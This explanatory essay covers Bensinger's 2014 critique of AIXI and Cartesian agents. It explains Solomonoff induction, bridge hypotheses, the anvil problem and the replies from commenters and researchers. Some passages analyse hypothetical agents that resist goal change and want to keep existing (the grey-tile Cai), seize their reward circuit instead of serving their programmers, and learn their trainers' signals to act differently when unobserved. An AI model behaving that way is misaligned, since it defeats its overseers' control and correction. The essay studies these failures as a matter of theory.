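# Bensinger's "Bridge Collapse" and the argument that Cartesian agents such as AIXI fail

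## The 2014 post and the theory it criticises

"Bridge Collapse: Reductionism as Engineering Problem" is an essay by Rob Bensinger about how a reasoning machine should take account of the fact that it is itself a physical object. He published it on 18 February 2014 on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. The essay criticises a family of mathematical models of ideal reasoning in which the agent and its environment are two separate machines that exchange signals. The best known of these models is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Bensinger argues that a real AI that took this picture literally would misjudge its own situation. He calls such an AI Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from body.

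"Bridge Collapse" is one of five essays that Bensinger (2020) collected as *Naturalized Induction*. The series opened in late 2013 with *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, about a toy agent that has to work out how the colours it perceives relate to the world outside it. A short piece, "Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?", came out in January 2014. "Solomonoff Cartesianism" came out on 2 March, after "Bridge Collapse", and *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) on 18 March. "Bridge Collapse" discusses toy machines and leaves AIXI to the next post, so the detailed case against AIXI is in the two March essays.

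Many of Bensinger's arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI. In October 2013 Yudkowsky met a few outside critics to discuss MIRI's plans. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he told them his next job was to describe a batch of open problems in "Friendly AI" as quickly as he could, perhaps writing the first draft on Facebook. Friendly AI was his name for a very capable AI that acts on human values. A note under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* says that Yudkowsky then wrote out his thoughts on the problem Bensinger's posts address on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger worked out a structure and drafted the posts, and Yudkowsky and several others commented heavily on the drafts. This was meant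 to take as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible. In *The Problem with AIXI*, most of which is an invented dialogue, Bensinger introduces himself as "channeling Yudkowsky's arguments, and supplying some of my own".

### Two machines that pass symbols

Bensinger criticises a model that consists of two connected Turing machines, one the agent and the other its environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls it the cybernetic agent model. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed, finite list of rules. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes back a percept, and the agent reads the percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. Hutter explains that only the agent receives rewards because humans will eventually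 be part of its environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. Each machine also has a work tape for its calculations, which the other machine cannot access.

Bensinger names the agent Alice and the environment Everett, and simplifies the model enough to work through by hand. The two machines exchange single bits. There is no separate reward. Alice prefers to receive 1s, which means only that its program outputs whichever bit is most likely to bring back a 1. Alice's work tape holds four hypotheses about Everett, each with a probability of 25%. Suppose Alice outputs a 1 and then receives a 1.

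| Hypothesis about Everett | Reply if Alice sends 1 | Reply if Alice sends 0 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Always outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Copies its input | 1 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses its input | 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |

Two hypotheses predicted a 0 and are ruled out. The other two correctly predicted a 1, and because they started with equal probability, each now has a probability of one half. Sending a 1 brings back a 1 under either hypothesis, while sending a 0 brings back a 1 only if Everett always outputs 1. Alice therefore sends 1, receives 1, and repeats this forever. It never finds out whether Everett is copying it or would have output 1s anyway, and it has no reason to, because it only wants 1s.

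With only four hypotheses, however, Alice is a weak agent. If Everett alternates between 1 and 0 whatever it receives, its second reply rules out all of Alice's remaining hypotheses, and Alice cannot represent what Everett is actually doing. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it can assign a probability above zero. As Bensinger describes it, the research programme he is criticising tries to make that class as large as possible, assuming that the agent has unlimited computing time and that Everett always waits its turn.

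### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff had worked out the most general version of this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, for the simpler case of a reasoner that predicts but doesn't act. The reasoner sees a string of bits and has to give a probability for the next one. Its hypotheses are all the programs for some fixed universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program).

Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is the probability of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit of the machine's input. The machine is designed so that no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

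As the data come in, the reasoner throws out every program whose output disagrees with them. What remains determines the forecast. In the notation of Hutter, the probability of a string $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine and the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the value of $\xi$ for the string with a 1 added, divided by its value for the string so far.

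Suppose only two programs fit the string 0101010101. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 13 bits long, alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s. (The lengths are invented.) The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so the method gives a probability of 8/9 that the next digit is 0. If it is 0, the longer program is permanently ruled out. The full method does the same with infinitely many programs. Hutter sees in it both Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for simple ones.

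The method owes its standing to a theorem about its errors. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence. At each step, take the probability that the reasoner failed to give to the digit that actually came, and square it. For any sequence that a program can generate, the sum of these squares over the whole infinite future satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K$$

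where $x_t$ is the digit at step $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the digits before it. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the sum cannot exceed about 347. A digit to which the reasoner gave a probability of one half or less adds at least a quarter to the sum, so this can happen fewer than 1,400 times, ever. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences with chance in them, provided that a program can compute the probabilities. The choice of universal machine makes little difference here, since it changes $K$ by no more than a fixed amount.

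Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if we ignore the computation it requires. Bensinger accepts much of this, calling Solomonoff induction the leading contender for a formal account of universally correct inductive reasoning, "albeit physically unrealizable".

That qualification refers to the fact that no computer can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general test can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. A computer can therefore keep improving its estimate of $\xi$ indefinitely, but it cannot in general determine how close the estimate is.

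### AIXI

AIXI is what results when the reasoner may also act. Hutter put the name together from "AI" and the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi), as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

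Here $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life, a large number fixed in advance. The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the cycle.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program $q$ is now a candidate environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. It adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly these observations and rewards. Programs whose output doesn't match what has already happened drop out, as they did for Alice. The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end.

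The alternating "max" and "$\sum$" signs represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over the percepts that might follow an action, weighted by their probability. Each "max" represents the assumption that the agent will take the best action available once it has seen that percept. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it considers an opponent's replies where AIXI averages over possible worlds. The "$\arg\max$" picks out the action that begins the best plan. AIXI takes that action, reads the percept that follows, and repeats the whole calculation.

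Alice uses a simplified version of this formula, with four equally weighted environments in place of all programs and the incoming bit in place of the reward.

AIXI inherits the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction. Hutter described it in 2012 as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure eventually settles on the right action, but an observer could not tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that finding the best action may be harder than that unless one accepts an action within a small margin of the best.

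Hutter constructed AIXI*tl* to get round this. It searches through candidate agents, each of which is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. Hutter also considered leaving the long and slow environments out of AIXI, but rejected that design because it would beat only agents that plan by brute force. Before the first cycle, AIXI*tl* goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, as measured by $\xi$. It then discards those longer than $l$ bits. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for at most $t$ steps, sets the estimate to zero for any that don't answer in time, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. The proof requirement prevents a bad program from being selected because its estimate is too high.

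Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as good, by this measure of justified claims, as any program within the limits on length, time and proof. It discards a program that acts well if the program's worth cannot be proved within the limit on proof length. AIXI*tl* needs computing time per cycle of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. For programs of only 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is already about $10^{301}$, and the initial search for proofs usually takes far longer. Hutter thought that a direct implementation would be possible, at best, in toy environments.

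### A definition of optimal behaviour

Hutter never offered AIXI as a design to build, so it would be unfair to hold these numbers against the theory. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not tell anyone how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. He suggests AIXI as such a statement, a mathematical definition of AI. It describes how well an agent can do with a given amount of experience, ignoring how much computation that would take. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" and a gold standard at which practical programs should aim. By then researchers had written a workable approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given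 the rules.

The claim that AIXI is optimal is weaker than the corresponding claim for prediction, as Hutter acknowledges. He shows that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Many agents could still do better than AIXI in the one environment people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would drive much more safely than AIXI because it starts out knowing a great deal about our world. Hutter's paper presents the stronger claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, as something he expects to be true. He also points out that no acting agent can have an error bound like the one for prediction, because a wrong action can permanently rule out rewards, while a wrong forecast doesn't change the sequence being predicted.

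*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) weakened the claim further by showing that the choice of universal machine, which makes little difference in prediction, can matter enormously for AIXI. Some choices give AIXI starting beliefs that cause serious malfunctions, and it explores too little to ever correct them. Alice, for example, lost nothing by never testing what a 0 would bring, but an agent with worse starting beliefs might leave a far better option untried for the same reason. Adding an extra incentive to explore reduces the problem.

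Bensinger set out to contest Hutter's claim that his theory had reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions". If Hutter is right, the remaining task is to find approximations to AIXI that need less and less computation. Bensinger and Yudkowsky thought that AIXI was the wrong ideal for any agent made of matter, and that a better approximation would have the same fault.

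## Why Bensinger calls these agents Cartesian, and what bridge hypotheses would add

Such an agent fails because it can only come to believe something that its hypothesis class contains, however much evidence it receives. With four hypotheses, Alice could never work out that Everett was alternating. Giving her every possible program would fix that failure, but in the cybernetic agent model each program is still a separate machine that reads the agent's actions and sends back percepts. Bensinger points out that no physical agent lives in a world like that, because its surroundings can change it without sending it a percept.

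A volcano, for example, harms a robot by destroying it, not by feeding unhelpful bits to its sensors. A pill might erase an agent's memories. In the toy model, the equivalent would be Everett writing on Alice's work tape or smashing Alice flat. An AI that believed it was in Alice's position would believe that its environment can't affect it in ways it doesn't immediately detect, can't edit its source code and can't force it to halt. These beliefs are false of every real computer. Because an agent acts on its beliefs, it will choose badly whenever these effects matter, and more data or computing power won't help if the true hypothesis isn't in its hypothesis class.

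Bensinger calls a model or procedure Cartesian if it treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe. A Cartesian reasoner can perceive and perhaps alter physical processes, but it cannot be one. Descartes held that minds and brains affect each other although each can exist without the other. In Bensinger's version, the agent's sensory data replace the mind, and whatever the agent supposes causes those data replaces matter. The agent needn't be conscious for the comparison to hold.

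Bensinger's definition of a Cartesian agent doesn't require the agent to expect to live forever. He explains in a footnote that an agent could place a barrier between its thoughts and the world and still expect its experiences to end. Descartes did think that his mind could exist without his body, and Yudkowsky called a similar worry about AI the anvil problem. An agent that can't represent its own destruction might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens. Bensinger thinks AIXI has this fault as well as the barrier.

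### "Gravity drowned"

Bensinger begins his post with TALE-SPIN, a program that shows what can go wrong when a system has too few distinctions. It wrote stories by inferring how characters would respond to problems. In a story from 1976, Henry Ant slips and falls into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and the story ends "Gravity drowned." A similar problem could arise if one tried to cure Cartesianism by abolishing the distinction between the agent's thoughts and everything else.

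The program reached this conclusion logically. Its rules for involuntary movement covered characters whom other characters pull or carry, and it handled falling the same way, with gravity as the character doing the moving. If gravity had moved Henry into the river, then gravity must be in the river too. Henry had a friend nearby to rescue him, but the program represented gravity as having no friends and no ability to swim.

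A reasoner of this kind might try to work out the angular momentum of the bit string 000110. A Cartesian agent makes the opposite mistake, since it can't consider that some state of its hardware might *be* the computation 000110. Bensinger wants an agent to keep its data and its hypotheses distinct, because it must use the data to correct the hypotheses. But he also wants it to be able to believe that both are physical processes in a single world. Bridge hypotheses are supposed to make this possible.

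### Two theories of a coloured world

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains the idea with an agent called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at each step. Cai starts by assuming that the world is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, grey or black, and changes by fixed rules that depend only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, and guesses that the four patches show its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

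To predict the next colours, Cai needs a theory of how the tiles change and a theory of which tiles produce which colours. The second of these is a bridge hypothesis. Here are two combinations that fit what Cai has seen:

- **Hypothesis A** has a simple bridge: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
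- **Hypothesis B** has simple physics: adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. Its bridge is the same as A's with one exception, which is that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

The table shows both hypotheses through Cai's four observations and one step further. Cai's own tile and the bottom row stay black, and any tile not listed is white.

| Step | Colours Cai sees (south, west, north, east) | Tiles according to A | Tiles according to B |
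|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | north black, east grey | north and east grey |
| 4 | cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | north-east grey | north-west and north-east grey |
| 5, if A is true | cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | north black, east grey | |
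| 5, if B is true | cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta | | north, east and west grey |

The two hypotheses diverge at step 3, where Cai sees cyan to the north. Under A the northern tile is black, while under B it is grey and Cai's vision misrepresents it. If it is grey, it turns the north-west corner grey at step 4, where Cai can't see it, and the western tile grey at step 5. Cai will then see magenta in the west instead of yellow. So hypotheses that differ about Cai's eyesight also differ about the layout of the world, and therefore about what Cai will see next.

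Until step 5, Cai can only compare the two by their prior probabilities. As in Solomonoff induction, it should give simpler hypotheses more weight, but it has to count the complexity of both the bridge and the physics. If Cai doesn't penalize complex bridges, it could believe that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If Cai penalizes them too heavily, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, because then the bridge only has to state that whatever Cai experiences exists.

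The comparison also depends on how much a bit of bridge counts relative to a bit of physics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A takes 10 bits to describe its bridge and 40 for its physics, while B takes 20 and 25. If all bits count equally, B's total is 5 bits lower, so it starts with 32 times the weight of A. If each bit of bridge counts double, A's total is 5 bits lower and it starts with 32 times the weight of B. Bensinger doesn't say how much each should count.

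### Bridge axioms

A designer could avoid all this by fixing the bridge rule in advance. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls such a rule a bridge axiom. The agent doesn't doubt it and can't revise it. Alice has one, since it takes for granted that a 0 from Everett is a perceived 0 and a 1 is a perceived 1. Bensinger objects that the designers of a real AI don't know for certain how its perceptions arise from physics, and that making the AI unable to doubt the rule wouldn't justify its certainty. The rule is also likely to become false if the AI's hardware changes much over its life.

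Bensinger says AIXI also has a bridge axiom, because it identifies its percepts with the output of whichever program is producing them. AIXI can be uncertain about which program that is, but never about whether its percepts are the program's output.

One commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* thought this underestimated AIXI. If a program in AIXI's hypothesis class simulates a whole physical universe, it also needs code that finds AIXI's machine in that universe and reads off its inputs. Different programs contain different versions of this code, and AIXI discards the programs that predict badly. The commenter called the code AIXI's phenomenological bridge, and pointed out that nobody had to add it to the formalism. This seems right but incomplete. Solomonoff induction even penalizes complex bridges, since a bit of locating code adds as much to a program's length as a bit of physics.

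The commenter conceded that the code might have nothing to read once the machine no longer existed, and that AIXI would then have to use another model of its inputs. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* treats this as a case that an adequate bridge has to cover. In a comment there, Bensinger writes that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should include the physical conditions under which it has no experiences.

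### A Cai that wants grey tiles

So far, Cai's bridge hypotheses only connect its experiences to its surroundings. Bensinger notes that this isn't enough to make Cai a naturalistic agent, because one could treat the surrounding tiles as Everett's work tape and Cai as another Alice. Cai is still Cartesian if all its hypotheses are about how its perceptions correlate with changes in the environment, so it also needs hypotheses that connect its experiences to its own hardware.

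Humans had to discover their bridge hypotheses. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and people learned otherwise by opening heads and examining the contents under microscopes. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* suggests that an AI might have an easier time. It could examine its own transistors, find that each has a positive or a negative voltage, and then have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its thoughts. It could also use internal evidence. If it could sense how much memory it was using, it could infer that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory.

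Suppose Cai occupies a block of tiles in a larger grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, and its goal is to turn as much of the world as possible grey. Bensinger describes how it could reason. Cai believes its perceptions correspond to the tile on its left. If something damages that tile, Cai's beliefs will no longer track the world, so it will choose its actions poorly and make fewer tiles grey. Cai therefore protects its sensor, and it protects its motor because its decisions have no effect without one. If it learns that another part of its body holds its goals, it will refuse a pill that would foreseeably alter that part, since the altered Cai might not make things grey. It also has a reason to go on existing, provided it thinks it is better than chance at producing grey tiles.

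Cai's programmers don't have to list these dangers beforehand, whereas the designers of a Cartesian agent would have to train it to avoid whatever sights and sounds they expected to precede each kind of damage. Cai also doesn't need a complete model of itself. It can treat most of its reasoning as a black box, so long as it knows roughly which parts of its body that reasoning depends on.

This only works if Cai cares about the tiles themselves. An agent that cared only about *seeing* grey would have much less reason to keep its sensor accurate. In the comments, Bensinger agreed that a Cartesian agent could also have goals about the outside world, such as making paperclips, and mentioned a design of this type by Alex Mennen. He wasn't sure how much it would help. Such an agent might tamper with its camera until it saw paperclips everywhere, believing it was creating real ones.

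### An open problem

Bensinger's name for the missing theory is naturalized induction. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* states the problem as the failure of the leading models of induction to let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world. A solution would need several parts:

- a definition of a hypothesis as a description of a world, in place of a program that prints percepts
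- a decision about how many kinds of world the agent should be able to consider
- starting probabilities for physical laws and for bridges
- a way for the agent to take account of the fact that it exists, and of the possibility that there are copies of it

Bensinger offers no algorithm for any of this. He says that even formalising how bridge hypotheses should work in principle is an open problem. In *The Problem with AIXI*, his invented opponent objects that he hasn't shown that preferring simple universes and simple bridges would lead to better results than Solomonoff's method, and that the idea might just be too vague for anyone to see its flaws. Bensinger calls this "a completely reasonable worry".

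In the comments, Bensinger was unsure how wide a range of worlds an AI should consider. He thought that people building an AI around 1900 might have restricted it to worlds made of atoms, and that researchers today could make a similar mistake. But he also suspected that an AI might need a narrower range of hypotheses than humans have, because humans would have to check its starting probabilities before switching it on, and nobody has an obvious way to measure the complexity of, say, a world that no computer could simulate. A commenter called glomerulus replied that an agent can use evidence to correct a probability that is slightly too high, but can never recover from a probability of zero.

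That is essentially Bensinger's own complaint about Cartesian agents. He replied that there isn't time to include every hypothesis, so researchers should extend the range where doing so is likely to affect the AI's decisions. This is a fair defence, since damage to the computer is much more likely than the discovery that physics is uncomputable. But it means he has to show that the hypotheses missing from the cybernetic model matter in practice, because he can't object to missing hypotheses as such.

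### Would a good learner find out anyway?

In a comment on Bensinger's post, V_V disagreed, arguing that an intelligent agent learns whatever model best explains its observations and helps it reach its goals. If a good model has to represent the agent itself, the agent will learn that too. Humans start with an intuitive belief that mind and body are separate, then revise it in light of evidence. Even people who say they believe in souls know that drugs and head injuries affect thinking, and they act accordingly.

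The example of humans doesn't refute Bensinger, though. He had already observed that people find it very easy to imagine a pill that alters their memories. Human dualists can consider the right hypothesis from the start and only need evidence for it, whereas Bensinger claims that a Cartesian agent can't consider it at all.

In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger had said that AIXI can consider "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is about which thing in the world is *me*. V_V's better argument was that AIXI can consider hypotheses of this kind. V_V described a program that simulates a world, carries out the agent's next action, then ignores all its later actions and hands control to a subroutine in the simulation called AGENT. An agent that took this program seriously could work out that dropping an anvil on AGENT would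 end high rewards.

Nothing in the program identifies AGENT as the thing doing the reasoning, but the program still represents what a physical agent most needs to know: its future behaviour depends on an object it can break. If V_V is right, the agent has the true hypothesis in every sense that matters for action, and the question is whether it would ever give that hypothesis enough weight. Bensinger had already partly accepted this. He granted that AIXI's hypotheses include simulated experts who could advise it on how to behave like a naturalist, but said the trouble was their low starting probability. V_V agreed that getting AIXI to learn to favour such programs was a problem, and suggested that built-in assumptions and teaching might solve it, as they seem to for humans.

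V_V also accused Bensinger of conflating two problems. The first is how to learn by trial and error when some errors are permanent. Researchers in reinforcement learning know this problem well, and V_V doubted that it has a general solution, because the learner needs either prior knowledge of the particular environment or supervision. The second is how to choose actions that may modify the agent. V_V thought this was easier, since a computable relative of AIXI could represent itself as part of its environment. An agent could understand "destroys me" to mean that it permanently loses the ability to gain reward.

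Bensinger accepted this last point, and said that if a crude fix could make the flaws harmless, there would be no need to abandon Solomonoff induction. He doubted a crude fix would work, because an agent has to understand all the physical conditions its thinking depends on, and staying alive is only one of them. He later in effect answered the charge of conflation in a reply to another reader. He wrote that a newborn that has never seen anything dangerous might drop an anvil on its head out of ignorance, while a Cartesian would do it because of the assumptions it started with. Every learner is ignorant of something, but a designer can hope to remove the bad assumptions.

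### Doing without bridges

Bensinger had reservations about his own remedy, and in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* he calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". They draw a permanent and artificial line between two kinds of belief, and a designer might give the two the wrong relative weight. Rules that suit one kind of brain might also fail to predict what happens when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware. A line between sensations and the world also seems to resemble the dualism that he set out to remove. If the agent is purely physical, one might expect a complete description of physics to make the bridges redundant.

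Bensinger replies that a single world doesn't require a single way of representing it. An agent that learns from experience needs data, hypotheses, and a bridge between them. Without incoming data, Cai's picture of the world would never change. Without hypotheses, it would see colours but expect nothing. With both but no bridge, it would collect data but never use them to revise its beliefs. Some bridges connect one sense to another and don't involve physics, such as "I see yellow whenever I taste isoamyl acetate."

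The argument shows that an agent that learns by updating hypotheses about the world needs some link between those hypotheses and its observations, but not that the link must be a separate category of belief. In a Solomonoff program, for example, the link is the part of the code that locates the agent's observations in the modeled world.

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* names one framework that might avoid the issue, updateless decision theory. An agent using it never updates its beliefs, and instead chooses in advance a policy for responding to every possible input. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explained how this could replace bridges. The agent has a description of its own program and a set of programs that might be the world. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world turns out like that". In the course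 of a proof, it would discover which transistors in the world carry out its program, without starting with any beliefs about transistors.

The difficulty then moves to the agent's goals. Its designers would have to define what they want in terms of the world's most basic constituents, and the commenter pointed out that nobody knows what a paperclip is at that level. The agent would also still need starting probabilities for the possible worlds. Bensinger said he didn't understand the theory well enough to judge whether it solved his problem. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* later made the bridge a mathematical operation instead, one that uses a hypothesis to work out roughly which computations the physical universe is running.

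## Would AIXI destroy itself? The argument and the replies

In "Solomonoff Cartesianism", Bensinger supposes that someone has built AIXI on a computer with unlimited computing power and rewards it for scientific exploration. It does so well that its builders let it design its own experiments, and one it chooses is to crush its own hardware with an anvil.

Bensinger calls this fault immortalism, one of three symptoms of Cartesianism he describes. AIXI tries to predict what it will see and what reward it will get after the anvil lands, although it should predict that it will see nothing.

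One problem is preference solipsism, meaning that AIXI's goals concern only its own inputs. Bensinger imagines an AIXI*tl* whose only sense is an outward-facing camera. It could learn about the computer behind the camera from the computer's shadow, a mirror, or a filing cabinet full of AIXI specifications. Eventually it would find that the state of a certain circuit predicts its rewards, and that setting the circuit directly is a more reliable way to get them than doing what its programmers want.

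The other is a failure to improve itself. AIXI might understand the physics of its hardware perfectly and still not see that its reasoning depends on that hardware. It would then have no reason to expect better hardware to improve its thinking.

Only some of these are mistakes by AIXI's own standard, which is to collect as much reward as possible. Seizing the reward circuit is an excellent way to do that, as Bensinger accepts, and is a problem only for the programmers. Dropping the anvil is a mistake if it cuts off rewards that would otherwise have continued, although AIXI would be choosing correctly given its beliefs. Failing to improve itself doesn't reduce the true AIXI's reward, because no upgrade could make its reasoning better, but it could greatly reduce the reward of a computable approximation.

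### The cost of a halting program

Bensinger blames the anvil problem on AIXI's hypothesis class, which he says contains no sequences that end. He thinks adding programs that halt wouldn't help, because they would be too complex for AIXI to assign them much probability.

Suppose one program has correctly predicted everything AIXI has seen, and a second is identical except that it halts once an anvil fills the camera's view. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits (an invented figure), the halting program starts with $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the other, or about one millionth. Both programs make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so even a century of earlier observations can't change that ratio. The anvil would destroy AIXI before it could observe anything that distinguishes the two programs.

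The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on what the original program looks like. In the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, one reader doubted that the immortal programs would be shorter. Suppose the best program simulates physics and reads AIXI's percepts from a simulated camera. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the signal stops without any special instruction. A program in which AIXI goes on seeing the laboratory has to make an exception to the physics for the camera, which takes extra bits. In that case the immortal program is longer and gets less prior weight.

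Nobody has proved which kind of program AIXI would come to favour. The answer may also depend on the choice of universal machine, since the number of bits needed to encode a halting instruction varies between machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* showed how much this choice can matter for AIXI.

A low probability of death wouldn't settle what AIXI does, either. Suppose it expects ten million units of reward over the rest of its life, and the anvil experiment is worth one unit. A one-in-a-million chance of death reduces its expected reward by about ten units, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone. But a program that predicts an enormous reward from the anvil might be no longer than the one that predicts death, and their effects on AIXI's choice could cancel out. Bensinger's argument therefore shows that AIXI has no particular reason to avoid the anvil, which is weaker than showing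 that it would drop one.

His premise also needs correcting. AIXI's standard hypothesis class already includes programs that stop printing, since no general test can weed them out. Bensinger mentions these programs in a footnote. One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on his March essays said that such programs could be read as a belief in death. The researcher estimated that AIXI's starting probability of dying at step $t$ is about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$. The researcher thought that suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but had no proof.

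### Xia's repairs

In Bensinger's dialogue, a character called Xia defends AIXI by proposing one repair after another. The most practical is to train AIXI with graded punishments. A human lowers its reward slightly as it starts to lift the anvil, and raises it as it backs away from a volcano. AIXI doesn't need a concept of death, as long as it predicts low rewards for dangerous actions. Xia adds that Solomonoff induction generalises extremely well, so an AIXI that has learned to avoid eight deadly things should recognise a ninth.

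Bensinger answers that AIXI would be learning to predict its trainers. If a threat is so exotic that they wouldn't notice it, AIXI will correctly predict no punishment and ignore the threat. Small punishments also leave open the possibility of a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and AIXI might jump to check. Xia could deal with this by making AIXI expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. But AIXI can see the trainer's hands approach the button before each punishment, so it will suspect that there would be no punishment without the hands. When it is alone, it can go to the edge and confirm this. Some jobs, such as rescuing climbers from cliffs, also leave little room for gradual warnings.

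The point about the hands is strong, because the better AIXI predicts, the sooner it works out how it is being trained. Any agent that cared only about reward would notice the hands, but one that understood its own body would have another reason to avoid the edge.

One of the anonymous researchers was more hopeful, arguing that adults teach children about danger in much the same way. AIXI might even be easier to raise than a teenager, because it explores no more than is strictly rational. The researcher thought trainers could in principle keep control indefinitely, though doing so over long periods might be very hard in practice.

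Xia also proposes a death symbol. Programs could print 0, 1 or 2, with 2 standing for death, and the designer would delete every program that prints anything other than 2 after a 2. Bensinger repeats the argument about halting programs. AIXI has never seen a 2, and there will always be a program that fits the same past, keeps printing 0s and 1s, and is shorter than any program that predicts death.

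Xia objects that an inductor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should predict 2 and then endless zeros, so it can foresee a permanent blank. Bensinger accepts this example but expects AIXI's life before the cliff to be a complicated series of ups and downs in which every punishment eventually stopped, not a countdown. He compares AIXI to someone who has had strange accidents with a toaster all morning but has no reason to conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt to make toast.

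A commenter then described an AIXI that could learn a good deal about death from losing some of its hardware. It runs on several machines in different cities, all of which share their data. Whenever someone destroys one of the machines, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that city. After a few such losses, it seems a simple enough prediction that destroying the last machine would leave AIXI unable to observe or act anywhere.

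### Death as one more environment

In another reply, the anonymous researchers go further and deny that AIXI needs to represent the end of its observations. Suppose AIXI runs on a miraculous chip inside a robot. For choosing actions, having no more observations is equivalent to seeing black forever and receiving a fixed reward, perhaps the lowest possible. AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that produce exactly these observations and rewards. If AIXI drops an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad, it makes a mistake that any learner could make.

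The researcher treated tampering with the chip in the same way. Suppose that after step 718, whenever AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm, the right arm moves. AIXI will think it chose the left arm and will see the right one move. A world that works this way is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn about it. If no program can describe the interference, a computable agent couldn't understand it either. The chip needs no upgrades, and AIXI can learn to improve the rest of the robot.

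This is a good answer to the charge that AIXI lacks the relevant hypotheses, but it doesn't address how much weight AIXI would give them, which was the point of Bensinger's argument about program length. It also assumes that AIXI remembers the action it chose rather than the one the robot performed.

### Reading missing probability as death

If one adds up the probabilities that AIXI gives to every possible next percept, the total is less than 1, because some of its programs print nothing further. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. In their notation, slightly simplified, it is

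$$L_\xi(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

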